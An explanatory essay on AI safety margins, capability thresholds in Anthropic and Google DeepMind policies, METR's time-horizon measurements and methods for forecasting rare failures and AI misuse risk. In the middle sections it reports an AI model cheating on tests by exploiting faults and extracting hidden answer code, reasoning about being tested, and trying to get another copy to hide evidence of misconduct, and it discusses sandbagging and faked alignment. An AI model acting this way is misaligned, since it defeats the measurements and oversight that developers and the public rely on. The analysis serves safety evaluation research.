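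The toxicologists' checks apply only to kinds of harm that someone has measured. Martin and colleagues warn that tests on adult animals cannot predict the effects of exposure at critical stages of development. If nobody has tested a chemical on pregnant animals, the data don't show what dose harms the fetus, and a limit set by dividing the adult dose by 100 may or may not prevent that harm.

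## Safety margins for AI models

Toxicologists can divide a dose by 100 and leave the limit in place for decades, because a chemical does not become more poisonous. AI models improve every few months, so a developer who sets a safety margin has to keep checking how much of it is left. The developer also has to choose what to treat as the load and the resistance, and there are at least two reasonable choices:

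| | Bridge | AI model as the structure | AI model as the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Traffic and wind | Difficult or hostile requests | What the AI model can do in a dangerous field |
| Resistance | The most the bridge can carry | The most pressure under which the AI model still behaves as intended | The most ability that the developer's safeguards can handle |
| Failure mode | A girder buckles | The AI model gives a user instructions for a weapon | Someone steals the AI model and plans an attack with it |

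Engineers can test a structure at 1.5 times the worst load they expect, but they cannot test an AI model this way because requests, like other program inputs, do not fall on a scale from mild to severe. A model that refuses a thousand clever requests may still answer an odd one. Dung and Mai (2026) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that some of these requests, called jailbreaks, still work despite massive efforts to stop them.

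Treating the AI model as the load is more promising, because computing power and task length range from small to large. But most of the other conditions that made safety factors work for boilers and aircraft are missing. An AI model's abilities may not grow smoothly, since better prompts, new tools or a little extra training can improve a finished model at a small fraction of its original cost. A company may run millions of copies of one model, but the copies are identical, so their record mostly shows how one design handles ordinary use, and the next model is a different design. Engineers could often find the crack that made a boiler burst, but Dung and Mai write that researchers do not understand well why AI models apply what they learned in training to new situations in the way they do. An AI model may also behave differently in tests than in use, whereas a beam behaves the same way in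 a testing machine as in a bridge.

### Buffers in computing power

Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude AI models, set a numerical margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised stricter safeguards for any model that could, for example, substantially raise the risk of a biological attack, and promised to pause training if the safeguards were not ready. To get a warning in time, it planned tests that a model should pass shortly before it became dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold "safety buffer" between the two points.

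The gap was measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that developers would have needed to train the AI model without any improvement in their methods. A company that doubles both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods therefore increases its effective compute fourfold. Google DeepMind adopted a similar scheme in May 2024, in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

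| | Anthropic, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4 times | 6 times |
| Longest time between tests | 3 months | 3 months of fine-tuning (further training) |
| Buffer | 6 times | At least 6 times, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Buffer left at the next test, at worst | 1.5 times | 1 (none) |

The last row follows from the others. Suppose an AI model just fails to trigger Anthropic's warning. By the next test, its effective compute may have grown fourfold, which leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the dangerous level. Aircraft have the same safety factor, but theirs is supported by ninety years of flying experience. The 1.5 had to cover any error in the tests and the training that continued while they were running. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, a model that just missed the warning could be at the dangerous level by the next round of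 tests, unless the real buffer was larger than the stated minimum.

Neither company could check the size of its buffer, the gap between passing the test and becoming dangerous, because measuring it would require training a dangerous AI model. Airbus, by contrast, could measure its wing's strength by breaking one. Anthropic also conceded that nobody can put a firm upper limit on what an AI model can do. A test shows only the minimum a model is capable of, whereas an engineer setting a safety margin needs to know the maximum load to expect.

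Anthropic tried to make up for this by making the test easy to pass. Its test for autonomy consisted of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, such as setting up a fake copy of a website to steal passwords for its service. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, so a model that succeeded 7 per cent of the time had about an even chance of passing. Passing half the tasks triggered the warning. This was sensibly cautious, but there was no way to tell whether the resulting buffer was twofold, sixfold or fiftyfold.

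### From a number to an argument

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Anthropic instead required itself to show that each AI model was far enough from a dangerous level, and to estimate informally how further development would change the results. It kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

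Anthropic also relaxed its rule on autonomy. In 2023, an AI model that passed half the autonomy tasks would have triggered stricter safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that such abilities did not require those safeguards, and passing led to more testing instead. This may well have been right, since Anthropic had chosen the original threshold partly as a placeholder. But Anthropic had only a revised threat analysis to support the change, whereas the ASME committee had decades of service experience to draw on when it lowered the safety factor for pressure vessels.

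In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now describes what the industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low and, separately, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. For each dangerous ability, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, and it no longer gives a fixed list of future safeguards. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its AI models every three to six months.

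Reaching a dangerous level also no longer triggers an automatic pause. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable AI model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet argue that the risk is contained, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. It says it may pause in other cases too. It reasons that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. That is a real problem, and Anthropic's preferred solution is for outside bodies to judge every developer's argument, roughly as in aviation. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic's response when its margin runs out will depend partly on what other companies do.

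Anthropic took the idea of an argument partly from the safety case, a document that many industries use to justify the claim that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper by safety case specialists, criticizes AI safety cases so far for relying mostly on tests of a finished model. It argues that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. The paper recommends starting the safety case before training, when a developer can still decide, for example, to leave dangerous biology out of the training data. Starting early also helps developers who lack a trustworthy margin, because they can reduce the load without having to measure it.

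Google DeepMind has kept its thresholds and says it applies some safeguards before an AI model reaches them (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added a further set of "tracked" levels in some fields. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers this an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. METR, which measures what AI models can do, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published frameworks of this general kind by December 2025. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that these frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

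### How long a margin lasts

A bridge loses some of its margin as lorries get heavier and steel rusts, but inspectors usually have decades to notice. The margin for an AI model shrinks much faster. If the relevant ability doubles every $T$ months, a margin of $m$ lasts

$$t = T \log_2 m$$

months. METR measures ability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, where the length is how long the task takes a skilled person. If developers judge that an AI model would be dangerous at a time horizon four times the present one, and the horizon doubles every four months, the margin is gone in eight months.

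| Margin | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 | 20 months | 27 months | 47 months |

At the middle rate, each doubling of the margin adds only four months, so even the toxicologists' factor of 100 would last little more than two years.

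Recent measurements give a rough check. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's AI model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond the previous one. Seven months later, METR's standard method gave 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, about four times as long. METR had changed its tasks in between and did not trust the second figure, so this is weak evidence for any exact rate of growth. Still, a developer who had set a fourfold margin in November would have had good reason to worry by June.

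The formula, used in reverse, also gives the size of the margin needed. Suppose a developer tests every six months and needs another six to build better safeguards. If the ability doubles every four months, it may double three times before the safeguards are ready, so the developer has to set the warning threshold at an eighth of the dangerous level.

Margins in computing power can run out faster still. In Anthropic's illustration, if effective compute grows ninefold in a year, the factor of 1.5 left over from its old buffer would have lasted about ten weeks. It would run out sooner within a single training run. In a three-month run at constant speed, the total computing power used grows by a factor of 1.5 in the last month alone.

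### One AI model, three time horizons

All of this assumes that the developer knows the present level, and METR (2026) had great trouble finding it for GPT-5.6 Sol. The usual method, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, is to give an AI model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. On some of them GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test or used methods that the task had ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more of this than in any public AI model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and the result depended on how it scored these attempts:

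| Scoring of the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

Each method has a plausible defence. Counting cheating attempts as failures seems right because the AI model has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving the attempts out avoids guessing whether it would have, but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes is too generous for measuring how well an AI model writes software, but is easier to defend for measuring whether it could break out of a computer system, because finding a hidden answer file is arguably part of that ability.

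Suppose a developer had decided that a time horizon of 45 hours was dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a fourfold margin by METR's standard method, but by the second method it would already have been past the limit. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. A margin of 8 would allow for a year of testing and preparation, but allowing for the middle figure as well would require a margin of about 50 (8 × 6.3).

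METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that the AI model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That judgement is reasonable, and the highest figure is probably much too high, since it extrapolates far beyond tasks that take a day. But the reassurance then comes from expert judgement about several kinds of evidence rather than from a margin between two numbers. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on information it had not made public, although METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions.

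### AI models that recognise tests

The cheating was visible, but METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents that included an attempt to get another copy of the AI model to conceal evidence of misconduct. Anthropic's current policy gives no guarantee against sabotage by its AI models, because they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

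If an AI model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the margin a developer measures applies only to the test. A model that performs below its ability will seem further from a dangerous level than it is, and one that behaves unusually well will seem to need fewer safeguards than it does. The developer doesn't know the size of either error, so can't choose a larger safety factor to cover it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly recognised official emissions tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, which no ordinary margin in the test limit would have covered.

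A clean test record is also weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose an AI model completed 3,000 trials without a failure, but recognised 90 per cent of them as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 300 trials were informative, so by the rule of three the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The tester may have no way of knowing what share of the trials the model recognised.

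METR found the obvious misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later AI models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer observed failures would normally justify more confidence in a boiler, but with an AI model they could mean either that the model had improved or that the test no longer detected its failures.

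MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* explains the danger using terms from oil refining. (MIRI is a research institute that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI. The author, a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, speaks only for himself.) An evident failure, such as a flat tyre, shows up in normal use, while a hidden failure, such as a flat spare, goes unnoticed until someone needs the part. If developers train an AI model to pass a test for deception, the model may become honest, or it may just get better at passing the test. In the second case, the training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one.

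Developers can avoid at least part of this problem. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the AI model's written reasoning, which investigators can therefore still check for signs of bad intentions. But evidence of a failure helps only if people act on it. NASA's managers knew for years that hot gas was eroding the Shuttle's O-rings, yet they kept launching.

### Whether engineering practice carries over

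Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that people worried about AI catastrophe were making a very bad mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 he added that the field should "write a damn specification", and imagined hundreds of pages describing required behaviour and acceptable error. Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) also treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, with lessons from aircraft and nuclear power, though it also discusses events that nobody can predict.

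Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies to Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He once worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe. They could not test the complete device in the sun's outer atmosphere, but it worked there the first time. They knew exactly what it had to measure and what heat and radiation it would meet, and they had a detailed theory of how it worked. They had also checked that theory against many laboratory measurements, which reveals surprises better than a pass-or-fail test.

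Byrnes argues that nobody can write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because the AI's value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, he could not have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. Byrnes also argues that specifying only what the AI must not do wouldn't solve the problem, because a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. He adds that if the AI reliably followed the spirit of the list, a single line telling it not to do bad things would be enough.

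A commenter pointed out that companies already write long specifications for their current AI models, covering requests for medical advice or for help with a bioweapon. Byrnes's objection is therefore much stronger for future autonomous systems than for today's chatbots. The objection also matters less for capability thresholds, where the developer has to define one dangerous ability and look for it, though even that is difficult. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since its February rewrite, and admits that the threshold has been hard to make measurable.

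His other argument, which is harder to avoid, is that developers can safely test an AI only where it can do little harm, but they want to use it where it can do a great deal. Similarly, a car may work 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm, dry track and fail at high speed in cold rain, and more testing on the track won't reveal the problem. Byrnes doubts that gradual progress solves this. Someone who fears that a large nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere can't settle the matter by testing one a tenth of the size and then one a fifth of the size. Smaller tests help only if the problem shows some sign before it becomes catastrophic, as when an overloaded beam bends before it breaks.

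Byrnes calls engineering standards the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time, but says nobody yet knows how to meet them for AI. The MIRI author similarly complains that refineries have years of failure records from which to estimate risks, while AI companies have benchmarks. He knows of no major AI company that has published an estimate of the risk that remains after its safeguards. Achiam and his critics therefore disagree more about whether anyone can apply such standards to AI now than about which standards would be good.

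### Safeguards that fail together

Another commenter on Byrnes's post offered a more hopeful idea. A company will run many copies of an AI model, so if 99.9 per cent of them behave well, it could try to combine them into a reliable system, as engineers often do with unreliable parts. But this requires the parts to fail independently, and identical copies are about the least likely to do so.

Developers more often plan to combine different safeguards. Dung and Mai ask whether these would fail together. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. As with the reactor pumps, a small overlap in causes makes joint failure much more likely. If 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that also disables the other nine, all ten fail together about once in 200 times.

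To judge the overlap, Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI models behave as intended with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into current practice: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI model, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger AI model. They find that all three share five weaknesses:

- the AI model's abilities advance too far or too suddenly;
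- it learns early in training to pretend to be well behaved;
- narrow training on something bad, such as insecure computer code, makes it misbehave more widely;
- judging its work is about as hard as doing the work;
- it generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

Combining these three techniques would therefore add little protection against any of the five. A better pair, by Dung and Mai's analysis, is debate, in which two AI models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers find and adjust the patterns inside an AI model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. The only weakness they clearly share is dangerous generalisation. But nobody has yet combined debate with a leading AI model, as far as Dung and Mai know, and nobody has shown that the pair would work together.

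The paper describes its analysis as exploratory. Its table lists one technique, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI models, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but its text warns that the technique may be prone to both. The paper also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which may fail for other reasons. Its finding about the three common techniques is more convincing than the rest, because all three adjust the same kind of AI model with feedback on its answers.

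Knight and Leveson could count shared failures by running their students' programs, but Dung and Mai had to reason from descriptions of the techniques. Researchers could run a similar experiment on existing safeguards by trying the same large set of jailbreaks on each and counting how many get past several of them. That would replace the guess of 5 per cent with a measurement, at least for common kinds of attack. It would not measure how often the safeguards fail together when an AI model recognises that it is being tested.

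## Estimating the probability of rare AI failures

When researchers test several safeguards against a large set of jailbreaks, they measure only the failures common enough to turn up in the test. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while AI models in use answer billions a day. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 1 in 1,000, or nearly a million failures a day at a billion queries. To try to get past this limit, some researchers estimate how often a particular AI model will produce a rare bad output. Others estimate the chance of serious harm in the world, which also depends on what attackers and defenders do.

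### Forecasting an AI model's worst answers

AI models generate text partly at random, so one that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply on the next attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces the bad behaviour. Researchers can use this probability to rank queries by how close they came to causing a failure, which they usually can't do with program inputs.

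The researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, they had an AI model write 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer, and discarded any that revealed it. They then calculated how likely the AI model under test was to respond to each query with a specific harmful sentence. AI models compute these probabilities as they run, so the researchers could read off values far too small to measure by repeating the query.

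Next they treated a small sample of the queries, say 1,000, as the test set and a much larger sample as the future. They converted each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and kept only the ten highest scores in the test set. Through these ten they fitted a straight line relating a score to the share of queries that exceed it, $S(\psi)$:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

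Among $n$ future queries, the most dangerous one should have a score that about one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S(\psi)$ to $1/n$ gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The line has a simple meaning if one writes each probability as 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, and counts the zeros. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries cuts the zeros by the same proportion. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test and the rest are forecasts:

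| Number of queries | Zeros | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 60 |

The forecast is that someone among a million users will find a query that causes a failure once in 60 tries, even though the test alone would give a developer little reason to worry.

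Many weak queries can also add up to a large risk. If users send one query each, the chance of at least one bad output is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

With a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance, this comes to 63 per cent, although no single query is dangerous.

### How close the forecasts came

Jones and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They measured the errors in powers of ten, which the table converts into factors:

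| Forecast | Average error, top ten scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability (from 1,000 test queries) | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one bad output (from 1,000 test queries) | 20 times | 330 times |

The bell curve did badly, as it does with floods and bank losses, because ordinary queries determined the shape of its tail. It underestimated the danger of the worst query 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the other method.

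The average error was a factor of 50, although 72 per cent of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of 2,000 or more on average. A developer cannot tell beforehand whether a given forecast will be close or far off, and the researchers list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

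They also ran a more realistic test, in which any answer with the key information counted as a failure. It took much more computation, because they had to sample at least a million answers per substance, with at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they gave an AI model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about, for example, avoiding being shut down. The forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The researchers acknowledge that an AI model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

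In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a narrower version of the problem. They estimated how often small AI models would produce one particular token (a word or part of a word) on artificial prompts. Their more successful method searched for prompts that led to the rare token, then adjusted the estimate to account for the search. In the same year, Hughes and colleagues found that the share of harmful requests that get past a model's safeguards grows predictably with the number of attempts at each request. Jones and colleagues extended these results to broad kinds of behaviour and to forecasts for individual queries.

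### What the forecasts assume about future queries

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, and using it means fixing the shape parameter of the scores at zero. Jones and colleagues justify this partly by analogy with how regularly AI models improve when trained with more computing power. A shape of zero means that the scores have no upper limit, so the forecast always predicts that enough queries will include one that works nearly every time. If an AI model's scores did have a limit, the forecasts would be too high, and increasingly so at larger scales. The researchers noticed an error of this kind when they used forecasts to decide which of two AI models should write the attacks. (The forecasts identified the better one 63 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for always choosing the more frequent winner.) Other flaws could produce the same pattern, but it is a reason to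 test whether the shape is zero instead of assuming it.

A more important assumption is that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This can fail because attackers study an AI model and change their approach, and ordinary users find new uses for it. A developer can reduce the difference by taking test queries from real use, but those queries won't include jailbreaks discovered later. The Ahr's flood curve was similarly limited because it was based mostly on winter floods. If the worst future queries rely on a trick that appears nowhere in the test set, the ten highest scores contain no information about it, however well the line fits.

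The researchers checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, which is three tenfold steps at most. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six, although they suggest that billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. The method is probably more trustworthy for continuous monitoring to warn of failures during deployment, which they also propose. A developer who recalculates the line every week from real queries has to forecast only a short way ahead, and will notice if the queries change.

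### From bad answers to harm in the world

A dangerous answer from an AI model causes harm only if someone uses it, completes the remaining steps and gets past the defences. To estimate the probability of this whole sequence, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the method that nuclear engineers use. The method needs changes because a fault tree ends in parts with known failure rates, such as pumps and valves, and nobody can divide an AI model into parts like these. Developers also keep retraining AI models, and a model may fail in a way that is not in the tree. The researchers compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

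Probabilistic risk assessment can be adapted to AI with three main changes. Assessors work through a list of the system's aspects, including its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can reach, so that they look beyond the well-known scenarios. They trace how these aspects could lead to harm in society, and also work backwards from the harm. Finally, they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the assumptions behind each choice.

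Broad probability ranges suit the evidence, but they widen quickly when combined. If a disaster needs four steps, and each has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the whole path has a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. Many decisions, though not all, would depend on where in that range the probability falls.

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, builds narrower and more numerical risk models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general approach, and Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cyber attacks. They choose a scenario and estimate the harm it would cause with little or no use of AI, from past cases, intelligence on attackers and expert review. They then estimate how much an AI model with given test scores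 would change each step. A simplified ransomware scenario, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year by 50 criminal groups | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| An employee falls for the message | 10% | 15% |
| The malware gets past the defences | 20% | 25% |
| The attackers lock important files | 25% | 30% |
| Successful attacks per year | 50 | 225 |
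| Damage per year, at $400,000 per attack | $20 million | $90 million |

Each input at most doubles, but the damage rises by a factor of 4.5. Halving any one of the three percentages would halve the damage, so the best target for a defender is the one that is easiest to reduce.

Nobody has a formula that turns a test score into the chance that malware gets past a company's defences, so the researchers ask experts. Each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval for an input. The procedure includes group discussion and is meant to reduce overconfidence. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario. To cover more scenarios, the researchers also had AI models answer as if they were experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. Using AI models to estimate the risk from AI models is somewhat circular, and their answers may agree without being accurate.

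A computer then draws a random value for each input from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a range for the damage. Suppose the experts are 90 per cent confident that each of the six inputs in the example (the groups, the attempts per group, the three percentages and the damage per attack) is within a factor of 2 of their estimate. If the errors are independent and lognormal, they partly cancel, and the 90 per cent range for the damage with AI is about $16 million to $490 million. If the errors all go the same way, the range is $1.4 million to $5.8 billion.

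Independence is a doubtful assumption here. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which is based on a workshop with 22 experts. They report that most current risk models assume independence anyway. Allowing for dependence takes effort because the number of input pairs to consider rises from 15 with six inputs to 45 with ten.

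### Networks that keep the dependence

A Bayesian network is a risk model that can represent such links. It consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of the variables that point to it. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each succeeds 30 per cent of the time if the attacker's AI model is highly capable and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. If the two cases are equally likely, each step succeeds 20 per cent of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives 1 in 3,100 for the whole attack. The correct figure is

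$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3)^5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)^5 \approx 0.0012,$$

or 1 in 820. If a test then shows that the AI model is highly capable, the network updates all five steps together, and the answer becomes 1 in 410.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to set the limits at which a developer has to act. Most of the company thresholds it collects describe an ability in words. Google DeepMind's, for example, referred to "sufficient uplift" with high-impact cyber attacks, which two assessors could easily judge differently. One of the company Magic's criteria was more quantitative, requiring that an AI model cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold. With a network, a regulator could instead limit the probability of a stated amount of harm,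 and the estimated probability would change with new evidence. The paper illustrates the approach with phishing and does not propose a final threshold.

However, the tables grow quickly. A variable that depends on ten others, each with two possible values, needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply many of them. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

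### What the risk models lack

People who helped develop all three approaches co-wrote the workshop paper, so its list of gaps is not hostile. They consider it a basic difficulty that nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail. Even cybersecurity's well-developed catalogues of attacks are incomplete, and for an AI system that escapes human control, there are no past cases to start from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they favour events that attracted attention over events that were likely or severe.

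As in the reactor assessments, an omitted scenario adds nothing to the estimated risk. Workshop participants therefore suggested that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high and can help compare two safeguards, but it cannot show that an AI system is safe enough.

The risk models also lack outcomes to check them against. Nuclear engineers could compare their calculations with a few real accidents, but the AI catastrophes that these risk models are meant to help prevent have not happened. Even for ordinary cyber attacks, sources differ widely on the damage, and records usually omit whether the attacker used AI. The baseline of attacks made without AI is also disappearing, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways outsiders cannot see.

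Researchers can still test parts of a risk model. They can set two groups of novices the same hacking task, give only one group an AI model, and compare the difference in results with what the experts predicted for that step. They can also vary each input to see which ones matter. The workshop paper treats these checks as partial substitutes for testing the whole model, since a risk model can be stable and consistent but still wrong.

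There is no agreement on how much risk from AI is acceptable. In aviation, regulators rather than airlines set the limit, at one in a billion per flight-hour. According to Ziosi and colleagues, British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which each company sets for itself. California's law on advanced AI defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, but developers must still set their own thresholds for the risk of one.

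Many developers also assess only the risk a new AI model adds to what is already available, such as a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If every release is 10 per cent riskier than the one before and each is accepted as a small increase, the risk more than doubles in eight releases. European transport regulators use a similar comparison but require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing ones.

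### Whether a poor number is better than none

Supporters of numerical estimates can point out that developers release AI models with or without them, so someone has already judged the risk to be acceptable. An explicit estimate shows others which assumptions that judgement depends on. It may be useful even if nobody trusts the total. In the ransomware example, the damage per attack affects both columns equally, so getting it wrong changes the $90 million but not the 4.5-fold increase. Two risk models can likewise give different figures for annual damage but rank the same safeguard as most valuable. This agreement is reassuring only if the risk models use different inputs, because two that rely on the same experts and tests will share their errors.

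The main objection is false precision. Several workshop participants doubted that detailed risk models are worth building with current data, because each added input is another guess, and a long calculation can make guesses look like measurements. Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that a single risk score can hide both the uncertainty and the variety of ways harm could occur. A developer who reports the two intervals and explains why they differ gives the reader much more information than one who reports "$90 million".

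One alternative is a safety case, which need not give a probability. But a reader still has to decide how far to believe its argument. Suppose the argument depends on ten claims, and an assessor is 99 per cent sure of each. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the ten doubts, or 10 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 90 per cent confident in the whole argument. To turn the remaining doubt into a chance of disaster, the assessor must also estimate the chance of disaster given a flaw, which is the same difficult term as in the correction for flawed arguments.

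*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes an attempt to assign such numbers to an argument that an AI model could not give much help with cyber attacks. The researchers struggled to reach a defensible figure, but the attempt exposed weaknesses in the argument that they could then fix. Ziosi and colleagues ask whether safety cases suit frontier AI at all, since safety cases were developed for mature technologies and cannot rule out unknown dangers. This inability to rule out unknown dangers is the most serious weakness of both safety cases and risk models, and combining them, as the workshop paper recommends, does not remove it.

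A rough estimate of the failure probability is probably better than intuition for choosing between two safeguards, since many of its errors affect both options. But when a developer has to show that an AI model is safe enough to release, an estimate that may be only a lower bound is worse than no estimate if people treat it as the actual risk.

Developers of the most advanced AI models who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to model and estimate the systemic risks of those models with "state of the art" methods, which the Code does not define. Ziosi and colleagues explain that an estimate may be a probability distribution, a range of percentages and euros, or a word such as "moderate". Developers must also decide in advance what risk they will accept, and give their reasons for releasing a model.

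The Code is stricter about margins. It requires acceptance criteria to include a safety margin for later improvements in the AI model's abilities, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave this margin out. A developer calculating it would also have to address the problem of dependence. With a limit of $500 million a year, the ransomware scenario would just pass at the upper end of the first interval and would exceed the limit more than elevenfold at the upper end of the second.
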